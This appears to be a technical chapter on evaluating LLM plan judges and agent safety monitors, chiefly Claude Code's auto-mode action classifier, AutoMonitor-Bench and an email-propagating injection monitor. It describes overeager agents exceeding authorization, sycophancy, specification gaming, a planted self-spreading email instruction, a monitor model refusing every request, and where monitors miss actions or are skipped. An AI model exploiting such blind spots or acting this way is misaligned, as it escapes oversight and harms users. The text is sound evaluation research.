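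Good plans may still matter. Most of these averages are close to the maximum of 3, which leaves little room for the score to distinguish good plans from bad ones. According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), LLM judges without a reference tend to give high ratings because most responses look strong on their own. Trying several plans also helped the search planner, but this explains only part of its lead. An agent without any plan completed 44% of the tasks in one attempt, and 53% when a judge picked the best of three attempts.

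High adherence didn't guarantee success either. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model's hierarchical agent completed only 16% of its planned steps but fixed 44.2% of the software issues, while the sequential agent completed all its steps and fixed 39.5%. The hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 steps and the sequential plans 3.8, so the hierarchical agent had more steps to complete. The sequential agent's perfect score is also partly a result of its design, since it changes the plan as it goes. Adherence is therefore most useful for diagnosis. If a good plan fails and adherence is low, the developer should look at the execution before rewriting the planner.

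Oota and colleagues also used a program to check whether the generic agent completed every planned step in the stated order. On ALFWorld, the agent did so in 22% to 27% of runs, depending on the model. This figure is uncertain because people often disagree about what counts as following a plan. Two annotators agreed on 71 of 100 runs, and their κ, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was only 0.35. The program's κ with each annotator was about as low (0.31 and 0.34).

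Sun and colleagues have better evidence that improving a plan improves the result, because they changed the plans and kept everything else the same. Three models each wrote a plan for each of 200 tasks from τ²-bench, then revised it once after Gemini 3 Pro described its errors. The share of plans judged correct rose by 30 to 41 percentage points, but the average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by only 0.03 to 0.07.

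Reward rose much less than plan scores did, which is a reason not to treat plan scores as a forecast of reward. The judge that criticized the plans also graded the revisions, which may have inflated the plan scores. The judge also had access to the reference solution, and its criticism may have included hints even though its instructions forbade revealing any of the solution.

### Can a judge grade a task it can't solve?

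La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* that a judge that cannot solve a task itself may fail to recognize a wrong solution. In their own experiments, GPT-5-mini judged plans written by stronger models, including GPT-5.4. On one task, planning a day of meetings in different places, GPT-5-mini solved only 24% of the problems on its own.

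To test how stable the verdicts were, the researchers had GPT-5-mini judge the same results three times. For plans that GPT-5.4 wrote directly, the highest and lowest success rates differed by an average of 6.8 percentage points across seven tasks, and by 12 points on the meetings task. For plans it produced with a classical planner, the average difference was 3.7 points. A developer who judged each system only once could easily mistake a difference this large for progress.

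This experiment shows that the judge was inconsistent, but it doesn't directly test the objection. GPT-5-mini had the correct answer each time and only needed to decide whether the plan agreed with it. Repeated judging also can't detect a mistake that the judge makes every time.

The answer key was sometimes faulty too. The meeting task comes from Natural Plan, a Google benchmark that also covers calendar scheduling and trip planning. La Malfa and colleagues found calendar problems with several valid solutions but only one accepted answer. In trip planning, the answer key counts a travel day as a day in both cities, so three days in Rome and two in Paris make a four-day trip. The researchers report that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count the travel day only for the city of departure, which makes the trip five days long, so the benchmark marks their plans wrong.

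This convention probably explains most of the gap in trip planning, where GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.4%. The two were almost equal on the meetings, at 85.3% and 84.4%. GPT-5.4's trip score is the most doubtful result, but it was also one of the most stable, with a difference of only 2 points across three judgings.

Other audits have found similar faults. *AgentSuite* reports wrong expected answers and unfair scoring in widely used agent benchmarks, and finds that these flaws can change how models compare. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists errors in the reference solution as one of its four main categories of benchmark defect.

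### Making the judge more reliable

Checking a plan can be easier than writing one, which is one reply to the objection. A judge doesn't need to solve Maria's case to see that the payment comes before the approval. Judges work best with narrow questions. Jia and colleagues replaced one general judge with several specialized ones, covering areas such as plan quality, plan adherence and tool calls. On 59 recorded runs of a research agent, the specialized judges found 267 of the 281 errors that people had labelled (95%), while the best general judge found 154 (55%).

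Part of that gain may come from having more judges, since each has a chance to notice an error. Judging the plan was also harder than the total suggests. With a hand-written prompt, the plan-quality judge found only 52.4% of the errors in its own category, and automatically tuning the prompt raised this to 76.2%. When Jia and colleagues repeated the grading, this judge's scores were the least consistent. More detailed rubrics raised its consistency from 0.63 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the researchers selected these rubrics for stable scores, which can still be wrong.

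A judge's accuracy has to be tested against human labels. Sun and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro this way on 720 plans and predicted steps, which it judged once with the reference and once without it. The last row of the table is calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 92.2% | 80.8% |
| Correct plans accepted | 97.1% | 89.8% |
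| Wrong plans accepted | 14% | 31% |

Without the reference, the judge accepted about twice as many wrong plans. This supports La Malfa and colleagues' concern, since a judge that could easily solve the tasks would need a reference less. But *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds that judges that rely only on references give low scores to correct answers that the references omit.

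Even with the reference, Gemini 3 Pro as judge accepted more outputs than people did for 10 of the 12 models, which narrowed some of the gaps between models. People accepted 86.7% of GPT-5's outputs and 70.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, while Gemini 3 Pro accepted 85.0% and 76.7%. The benchmark can therefore reliably distinguish GPT-5 from GPT-4o, but the 3-point difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on complete plans is too small to trust. The results also depend on the choice of judge, since agreement with people ranged from 75.1% to 92.2% across the five judges tested with the reference.

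Finally, a program can take over the parts of the judge's job that have clear rules. For the refund assistant, it can check that every tool exists, that each call has the required inputs and that approval comes before payment. The judge then only has to decide questions such as whether the plan does what Maria asked. For Natural Plan's trips, a program could check the flights, count the days and accept any itinerary that fits. It would still need a rule for travel days, which the request should also state so that the model doesn't have to guess.

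## A monitor in daily use: the action classifier in Claude Code

A sound plan can still lead to unsafe actions, so many developers also check each action just before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve most commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, users accepted 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to them. In auto mode, a language model serves as a safety monitor, allowing or blocking each action in the user's place. Auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*. Few safety monitors for agents have public error rates as detailed as this one's, and two university groups have also tested it.

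### What the classifier judges

The classifier checks only some actions. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a check, as do actions the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the classifier, because developers can review them later through version control. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

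For each of these actions, the classifier has to decide whether the user authorized it, which is harder than recognizing that an action is risky. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work on the same code). The agent listed branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Similarly, a shop employee who tells the refund assistant to "sort out Maria's coffee machine" hasn't authorized a $240 payment.

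The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the tools' results, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. But when Anthropic tried including the removed text, the classifier did worse on actions that went too far. Removing the user's messages as well gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

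The prompt contains more than twenty default rules for blocking. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. It also lists exceptions and describes which systems the user trusts. The classifier then works in two stages:

1. The first stage gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
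2. If the first stage flags the action, the model reads the same prompt again with a different final instruction, reasons in writing and decides. Only a block at this stage stops the action.

Most actions pass the first stage, so the second stage's slow, compute-heavy reasoning is rarely necessary. The second stage can clear an action that the first stage flagged but can't block one that it allowed, so adding it can reduce false positives but not false negatives.

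When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode stops and asks the user.

### Two error rates from separate datasets

Anthropic measured the false positive rate (FPR, the share of harmless actions blocked) on one dataset and the false negative rate (FNR, the share of dangerous actions allowed) on two others.

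| Dataset | Cases | Rate | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | FPR | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | FNR | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | FNR | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized, for example by using a password it happened to find. The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it. Anthropic generated the 1,000 leaks as attempts to send confidential data outside, so they needed no such labelling.

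Anthropic counts the 10,000 ordinary calls as harmless but doesn't explain how it confirmed this. If some were dangerous, every correct block would count as a false positive. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, the sample would contain about ten dangerous calls, and about eight of the 40 or so blocks would have been correct. The true FPR would then be closer to 0.3% than 0.4%.

The two rates need different data because FPR depends only on harmless actions and FNR only on dangerous ones. Ordinary work supplies plenty of harmless actions but very few dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, somebody would have to label about 52,000 randomly chosen calls to find 52 dangerous ones. Collecting the dangerous cases separately takes much less work, and the resulting change in the mix of cases doesn't distort either rate.

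Pooling the 10,000 calls with the 52 overeager actions would distort precision, because precision depends on how many cases of each kind Anthropic happened to collect. The pooled set would give 43 correct blocks and about 40 false ones, a precision of 52%.

Separate collection can also bias the FNR, because the dataset's 52 actions are only the ones that somebody noticed. If the classifier tends to miss the same actions that people miss, its real miss rate is higher than 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

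### How uncertain the 17% is

Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine misses, and a different 52 actions could easily have produced five or fourteen. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. One common version, the Wilson interval, contains every true rate p that satisfies

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of cases. The square root is the typical size of the chance error in a sample of n cases if the true rate is p. With nine misses in 52, the condition holds for values of p from about 9% to 30%.

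| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 misses in 52 overeager actions | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| 57 misses in 1,000 synthetic leaks | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |
| 40 false blocks in 10,000 calls | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |

So the classifier may miss anywhere from one in eleven overeager actions to nearly one in three. Measuring a rate of 17% to within five percentage points would take about 220 dangerous actions. The interval for the leaks is much narrower only because synthetic cases are easy to produce in bulk, and these may not resemble the leaks that agents cause in practice. All three intervals assume that the cases are independent, but calls from the same session often resemble each other, so the interval for the FPR is probably too narrow.

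The first stage's FNR of 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses, since three in 52 would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The second stage added only five or six misses on this dataset, so the increase in FNR that came with the lower FPR is also uncertain.

When a test finds no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. Its 95% upper limit is about 3/n, where n is the number of cases, because a true rate of 3/n would produce no errors in only about 5% of such tests. This "rule of three" applies to a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to try to hijack agents with planted instructions, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/720, or about 0.4%. But the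 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If repeats of a scenario always ended the same way, the test effectively had only 72 cases, and the limit would be about 4%.

The test is also weak evidence about the classifier itself. With all permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of them.

### How many of the blocks are right

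A user who sees a block wants to know how likely it is that the action was dangerous. This is the monitor's precision, and calculating it requires the base rate of dangerous actions, which Anthropic hasn't reported:

Precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × FPR)

With an FNR of 17%, recall is 83%. The table applies the March figures to 100,000 checked actions under two assumed base rates.

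| | 100 dangerous actions | 1,000 dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and blocked | 83 | 830 |
| Dangerous and allowed | 17 | 170 |
| Harmless and blocked | about 400 | about 396 |
| Precision | 17% | 68% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both columns, but in the first, five out of six blocks are false alarms. The uncertainty in the FNR has little effect on precision. With 100 dangerous actions, precision would be 19% at an FNR of 9% and 15% at an FNR of 30%. To predict precision, a developer should therefore find out how often the agent attempts something dangerous before measuring the FNR more exactly.

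By the same arithmetic, the first stage alone would catch about 93 of 100 dangerous actions but would also block about 8,500 harmless ones, so only 1% of its blocks would be right. The second stage is worth having because it removes about 8,100 of those false alarms and lets through about ten more dangerous actions.

Whether a precision of 17% is acceptable depends on who handles the blocks. If a security analyst spent five minutes on each of the 483 blocks, finding the 83 dangerous actions would take about 40 hours. In auto mode, the agent handles the block itself, and Anthropic reports that a false block usually leads to a single retry. That makes low precision much easier to tolerate. The 17 dangerous actions that the classifier allows are the bigger concern, even though they are only about one in 5,900 of the allowed actions.

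### From one action to a whole session

An FPR of 0.4% sounds negligible, but it applies to each action, and a long session contains many. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block among n harmless actions is

1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ

For 200 checked actions, the risk is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. Only actions that reach the classifier count, so the risk is lower in a session with 200 tool calls that are mostly file searches and edits.

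The classifier's errors are probably not independent, however. If it wrongly treats an action as outside what the user permitted, it may block every similar action in that session and none in the next. If errors were independent, the chance of it blocking three particular harmless actions in a row would be about one in 16 million. A session that reaches the limit of three blocks in a row has therefore almost certainly done so because the classifier repeated the same error or the agent kept trying something dangerous.

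Data from Gusto, a payroll company, allows a rough check of the 0.4% FPR. About 10% of Gusto's sessions had at least one block. If errors were independent and every block was false, that would correspond to about 26 checked actions per session, or fewer if some blocks were justified. Longer sessions would suggest that blocks cluster or that the FPR was lower at Gusto. Anthropic doesn't report how long the sessions were or how many of the blocks were justified.

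Misses add up in the same way. If an agent attempts four different dangerous actions in a session and the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83⁴, or 53%. If the agent instead repeats the same action four times, the classifier may give the same verdict every time, and the chance stays closer to 17%. A single deletion can cause serious damage, so a team that leaves agents running overnight should care more about the miss rate per session than the rate per action. Estimating the rate per session requires complete, labeled sessions, so a set of isolated actions like Anthropic's 52 isn't enough.

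### An independent test with ambiguous requests

The first outside test found a much higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests about routine maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs or restarting faulty services. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many things matched the description, and how sensitive the system was. For each request, the researchers listed the targets the agent was allowed to change and counted any action that affected something else as dangerous.

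The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus compared each action with the list. A person checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, allowed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| 160 that the classifier judged | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
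| 93 that skipped the classifier | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |

The 95% interval for the overall FNR is 73.8% to 87.4%. Ji and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole requests instead of single actions, because several actions often came from the same request. Treating the actions as independent gives nearly the same interval, about 74% to 87%.

The 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, as Ji and colleagues themselves point out. Anthropic's 52 cases were accidents in ordinary work, while these requests put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, where mistakes are most likely. The 81% also measures the whole of auto mode, including 93 actions that the classifier was never asked to judge. The whole system's miss rate combines the two groups:

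System FNR = share of dangerous actions that skip the classifier + share that reach it × classifier's FNR

In this test, 36% of the dangerous actions skipped the classifier, and it missed 70.3% of the 64% that reached it. The whole system's false negative rate (FNR) was therefore 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.703, or 81%. Even if the classifier had missed only 17% of the actions it judged, the system would still have missed about 47%. The 70.3% figure is useful to developers improving the classifier, but users who want to know how well auto mode protects them need the 81%.

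The system can also do better than its classifier, because other safeguards may stop actions the classifier allows. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in auto mode never automatically approves certain actions, including recognized attempts to delete critical folders and calls to any tool that the user or the organization has set to require approval.

More worryingly, the classifier hardly distinguished dangerous actions from harmless ones. Of the actions it judged, it blocked 30% of the dangerous ones and 32% of the harmless ones. Precision alone hides this weakness when the base rate is high. The classifier's precision of 55% seems far better than the 17% calculated above, but 57% of the actions it judged were dangerous, so blocking actions at random would have done about as well.

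The effect on the final result was correspondingly small. When Ji and colleagues ran the same requests with all permission checks switched off, the agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 42 in auto mode. The gain came from restarting services, where safe completions rose from 14 to 19 out of 32. Each request was run only once, so a difference of four tasks could be due to chance.

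### When nobody has told the monitor the rules

A later test in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the classifier did so badly. Three coding agents received the same 128 requests, including a newer version of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 as the classifier. This classifier missed 13 of 24 dangerous actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 harmless ones (37%).

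This is weak evidence that the classifier has improved since April. The 95% interval for 13 misses in 24 is about 35% to 72%, which includes the earlier 70.3%, and the agent was a different model that attempted different actions. The classifier's verdicts also changed when the researchers submitted the same 24 actions twice more: it missed 10 and then 16. A confidence interval based on one pass accounts for chance in which actions were sampled, but not for variation in the classifier's verdicts on the same actions.

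Yang and colleagues then examined the labels and found that, across the three products, 132 of the 143 dangerous actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool's results. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files from certain experiments but didn't specify that it should delete only the user's own. This is like expecting a shop's monitor to block refunds above $200 without ever mentioning the approval rule.

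The researchers next added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch. They submitted the same actions again, with these results for Claude Code:

| | Original request | Request with stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions missed | 67% | 8% |
| Harmless actions blocked | 42% | 2% |

Both error rates fell, which couldn't have happened just by making the classifier stricter or more lenient. Most of the original misses were therefore due to missing information, not an inability to judge. Yang and colleagues wrote the sentences from the answer key, so the stated limits were always complete and correct. Real users would forget to state some limits, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

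Stating the limits also changed the agent's behavior. When Claude Code attempted the tasks again with the new requests, it proposed no dangerous actions, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. The classifier's FNR is undefined in these runs because there were no dangerous actions to miss. A test of the classifier alone would not have shown this improvement in the agent.

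Another experiment shows why neither error rate is enough by itself. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Sonnet 5, misses on the 24 dangerous actions fell from 10 to 1, but false blocks on 224 harmless actions from other tasks rose from 23 to 134. Opus 5.5 refused every one of the 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict, so the lower miss rate came entirely from the refusals.

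In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in other monitors. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the action stays the same and only the permission changes. For instance, a refund is allowed while an employee has the authority to issue it and forbidden after a manager withdraws that authority. Each scenario has two permitted and two forbidden versions, so a monitor that always blocks gets half of them wrong. Three security experts independently labelled all 200 versions and agreed unanimously on 186.

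Jing and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with two output formats. It stopped all 80 forbidden actions with both formats, but it allowed only 10 of the 80 permitted actions with the first and 71 with the second. With the first format, the model often produced answers that the software couldn't read, and the software blocked the action each time. The model had actually decided to block only 22 of the 80 forbidden actions in that format. Evaluators should therefore count unreadable answers and refusals separately from the monitor's decisions to block.

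### Auto mode compared with human reviewers

Auto mode replaces a person who clicks "approve", so an evaluation should also compare its error rates with that person's. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The displayed command did not run, even if the tester approved it. Auto mode judged the same commands.

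| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Because both judged the same commands, differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers allowed, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed, which is too lopsided to be chance. The testers' rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

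The experiment is strong evidence that people who approve one request after another miss most dangerous commands. It doesn't show that auto mode is better than a careful reviewer. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if something went wrong. They knew they were in a study, but not which behavior it measured. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

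The commands were also clearly dangerous, and each session contained only one. Auto mode's miss rate of 11% therefore can't be compared directly with the 17% from March, and it doesn't show how well auto mode handles ambiguous requests like those in the April test. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the result depends heavily on which ones it chose. The comparison also leaves out false positives, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

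In another test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it protects, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This suggests that the improvement wasn't limited to known examples. Anthropic doesn't report the false positive rate before and after the change, so some of the gain may have come from blocking more actions overall, including harmless ones.

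The most direct evidence about harm comes from real sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to the use of their data. A language model graded how harmful each session's actions were, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Grade 7 corresponds to damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm (grade 7 or above) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

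These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't establish which mode causes less harm. Suppose users run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. About six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would then contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse despite its lower percentage. Users also choose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work. Counting harmful sessions among all sessions and assigning the mode at random would remove both problems.

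## Comparing monitors on labelled transcripts: AutoMonitor-Bench

Each test of Claude Code's classifier used its own set of actions, so we can't tell from the error rates whether another monitor would do better. Comparing monitors requires testing them on the same cases. For *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 22 language models whether each of 3,010 labelled transcripts contained misbehavior. Each transcript contains a request, an AI system's answer and sometimes the system's written reasoning. Most involve answering questions, writing code or solving problems, so the results are better evidence about monitors in general than about monitors for agents that use tools.

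### Two answers to the same request

The transcripts form 1,505 pairs. Both transcripts in a pair answer the same request, but one contains misbehavior and the other is harmless. Without pairing, a monitor can score well by recognizing the request. Suppose every dangerous transcript in a shop's test set involves a large refund and every harmless one involves a small refund. A monitor that flags every large refund would get a perfect score without checking for a manager's approval. In a pair, both transcripts would involve Maria's $240 refund and only one would skip the approval, so the monitor couldn't tell them apart by the size of the refund.

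A monitor that reacts only to features of the request, such as its subject or difficulty, gives both transcripts the same verdict and is wrong about one of them. Its FNR and FPR then add up to 100%, as they do for random guessing. The further the sum falls below 100%, the better the monitor tells the two transcripts apart.

| Category | Pairs | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 586 | Existing datasets with a better and a worse answer |
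| Sycophancy and bias | 481 | Answer keys, plus a test with and without a misleading hint |
| Specification gaming | 438 | Two reviewers who both had to agree |

In the first category, each program comes in a secure and an insecure version, which gives a fairly clear label. For harmful questions, the labels come from people who had compared two answers and preferred one. These labels are less reliable, because the preferred answer may also be harmful and the other may be only slightly worse.

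In the second category, the researchers added a hint such as "I'm certain that the answer is D" to problems with known answers. They kept a case only if the same model answered correctly without the hint and gave the hinted wrong answer with it. This excludes most ordinary mistakes. But because the misbehaving answer is always wrong and the harmless one always right, a monitor can tell them apart by solving the problem, without noticing the hint's influence. The category therefore partly measures skill at mathematics and science.

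Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The researchers added temptations to existing tasks, such as telling the model that the system would trust the model's own report on whether the tests had passed. The paper calls the reviewers domain experts in one place and PhD students trained in psychology and data science in another. The tasks include choosing firewalls and handling a patient's confidential information, which that training may not cover, so some of these labels may be less reliable than the agreement rule suggests.

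### Error rates by category

The models, all now old, had FNRs from below 10% to about 70%. Models with lower FNRs tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54). Across the models, safety violations were easiest to catch. Sycophancy produced many misses and few false alarms, and results for specification gaming varied widely. The paper gives exact rates by category for four of the models, shown here as FNR / FPR.

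| Model | Safety violations | Sycophancy | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% |

DeepSeek-V3 misses only 10% of specification gaming cases but flags 65% of the harmless answers. The two rates add up to 75%, compared with 54% for sycophancy, where it misses a third of cases. By this measure, specification gaming is the hardest category for every model in the table except GPT-4o-mini, which does worst on safety violations. A developer should therefore compare monitors on the kind of misbehavior that matters for their agent.

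Half the transcripts contain misbehaviour, so a monitor's precision on the benchmark is a poor estimate of its precision in daily use. Over all categories, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 15% of the transcripts with misbehaviour (FNR) and flagged 36% of those without it (FPR). Its precision is therefore 70% on the benchmark, but would be only about 2% if one transcript in 100 contained misbehaviour.

The prompt also changes the balance between the two errors. When Yang and colleagues asked the monitors to quote evidence for each alarm, Gemini's FNR fell from 15% to 7%, but its FPR rose from 36% to 58%. For Qwen3-14B, the longer prompt slightly lowered both rates.

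### Training on known misbehavior

Yang and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, as a monitor. Training on insecure code cut its FNR on insecure code from 59% to 0%, with an FPR of 3%. On specification gaming in code, however, its FNR rose from 49% to 86%. Training on the whole set of 153,581 transcripts also raised that FNR, to 70%.

AutoMonitor-Bench concludes that learning to spot familiar misbehavior transfers poorly to unfamiliar kinds. The misses support this, but the results for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, suggest that much of the apparent harm from training is a change in how readily the model flags answers. Before training, its FNR on specification gaming in code was 43% and its FPR was 47%, hardly better than guessing. After training on the whole set, the rates were 78% and 1%. The model missed more misbehavior because it flagged far fewer answers of either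 kind, but it separated misbehavior from acceptable answers slightly better than before.

### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Many monitors score each case and flag those above a threshold that the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous cases but also flags more harmless ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting recall against FPR for every possible threshold. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

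AUROC is useful for comparing monitors before anyone has chosen a threshold, but a monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold the developer will use. Here are invented scores from two monitors, each judging 100 dangerous and 1,000 harmless actions.

| Score | A: dangerous | A: harmless | B: dangerous | B: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
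| 0.5 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 950 | 0 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Monitor A scores 10 of the 100 dangerous actions higher than all 1,000 harmless ones, and the other 90 higher than 950 of the harmless ones. Its AUROC is (10 × 1,000 + 90 × 950) / (100 × 1,000), or 0.955. Monitor B's AUROC, calculated the same way, is 0.90.

Suppose the shop can tolerate an FPR of at most 1%, or 10 false alarms in this set. Monitor A would raise 50 at a threshold of 0.7, so it needs a higher threshold, at which it catches only 10 of the 100 dangerous actions. Monitor B catches 80 within the same limit. At an FPR of 5%, A would be the better choice, since it would catch all 100. AUROC covers all FPRs, including many that no shop would accept, so an evaluator should also report recall at the FPR the shop can tolerate.

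A real monitor showed a similar collapse. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a model that reasons in writing before it decides whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Nearly all its scores (99.8%) were practically 0 or 1, which leaves no room to adjust the threshold. At an FPR of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na promotes a rival monitor that doesn't reason, but gives no matching figure for it, so this is evidence of a weakness in the reasoning monitor and doesn't show that the rival is better.

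### A threshold that failed on new emails

A threshold chosen on one dataset may have different error rates on another. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested this with DonkeyRail, a public monitor that detects malicious instructions spreading between agents by email. DonkeyRail flags a reply whose wording is too similar to the emails the agent has read.

Xiao planted an instruction in one email telling the agent to add seven to a ticket number, write down the result and pass the procedure on. Xiao counted a reply as dangerous only if the next two agents both did the calculation with new ticket numbers, regardless of how the reply was worded. With GPT-6 Luna as the agent, 19 of 72 replies were dangerous.

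At its default threshold, DonkeyRail missed 8 of the 19 and flagged 70 of 192 harmless replies. Many of the false alarms were on replies that quoted an email or reused a template at the user's request. Xiao then used a separate set of 192 harmless replies to raise the threshold, with a limit of three false alarms.

| Threshold | False alarms on the replies used to set it | False alarms on new replies | Dangerous replies caught |
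|---|---|---|---|
| Default | not applicable | 70 of 192 | 11 of 19 |
| Raised | 0 of 192 | 15 of 192 | 1 of 19 |

The raised threshold had produced no false alarms on the first set of replies, but on the new replies the FPR was 8%, and 36% with GPT-6.1 Sol as the agent. The new replies used different request templates and email formats, and the experiment can't show which change mattered. In an earlier test where the templates stayed the same, a threshold set this way produced no false alarms, but it also caught none of the 13 dangerous replies. Half the harmless replies were quotations or reused templates, so the FPR on ordinary email would probably be lower.

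DonkeyRail's AUROC was 0.998 on its original test set, where the labels recorded whether the text contained a fixed phrase. It was 0.72 on Luna's 72 replies, which Xiao labelled by their effect on later agents. The two test sets contain different texts, so the labels may not explain the whole difference, but a monitor can be excellent at detecting a phrase and still be mediocre at detecting the behavior that the phrase was supposed to indicate.

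Xiao also found that the original researchers' code estimated error rates by interpolating between points on the ROC curve instead of counting flags. For one simple classifier, the reported FPR was 50%, but counting gives 23 false alarms in 1,500 cases, or 1.5%.

### What conformal calibration promises

Conformal calibration is a way of choosing a threshold with a guarantee about false alarms. It needs a set of n harmless cases that played no part in building the monitor. For a new case x, the evaluator calculates

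p(x) = (1 + number of calibration cases that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

and flags the case if p(x) is no greater than the target FPR. With 999 harmless actions and a target of 1%, the monitor flags a new action only if at most nine of the 999 score as high. If the new action is also harmless and comes from the same source, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so its chance of being in the top ten is 1%. Ties can only make that chance smaller.

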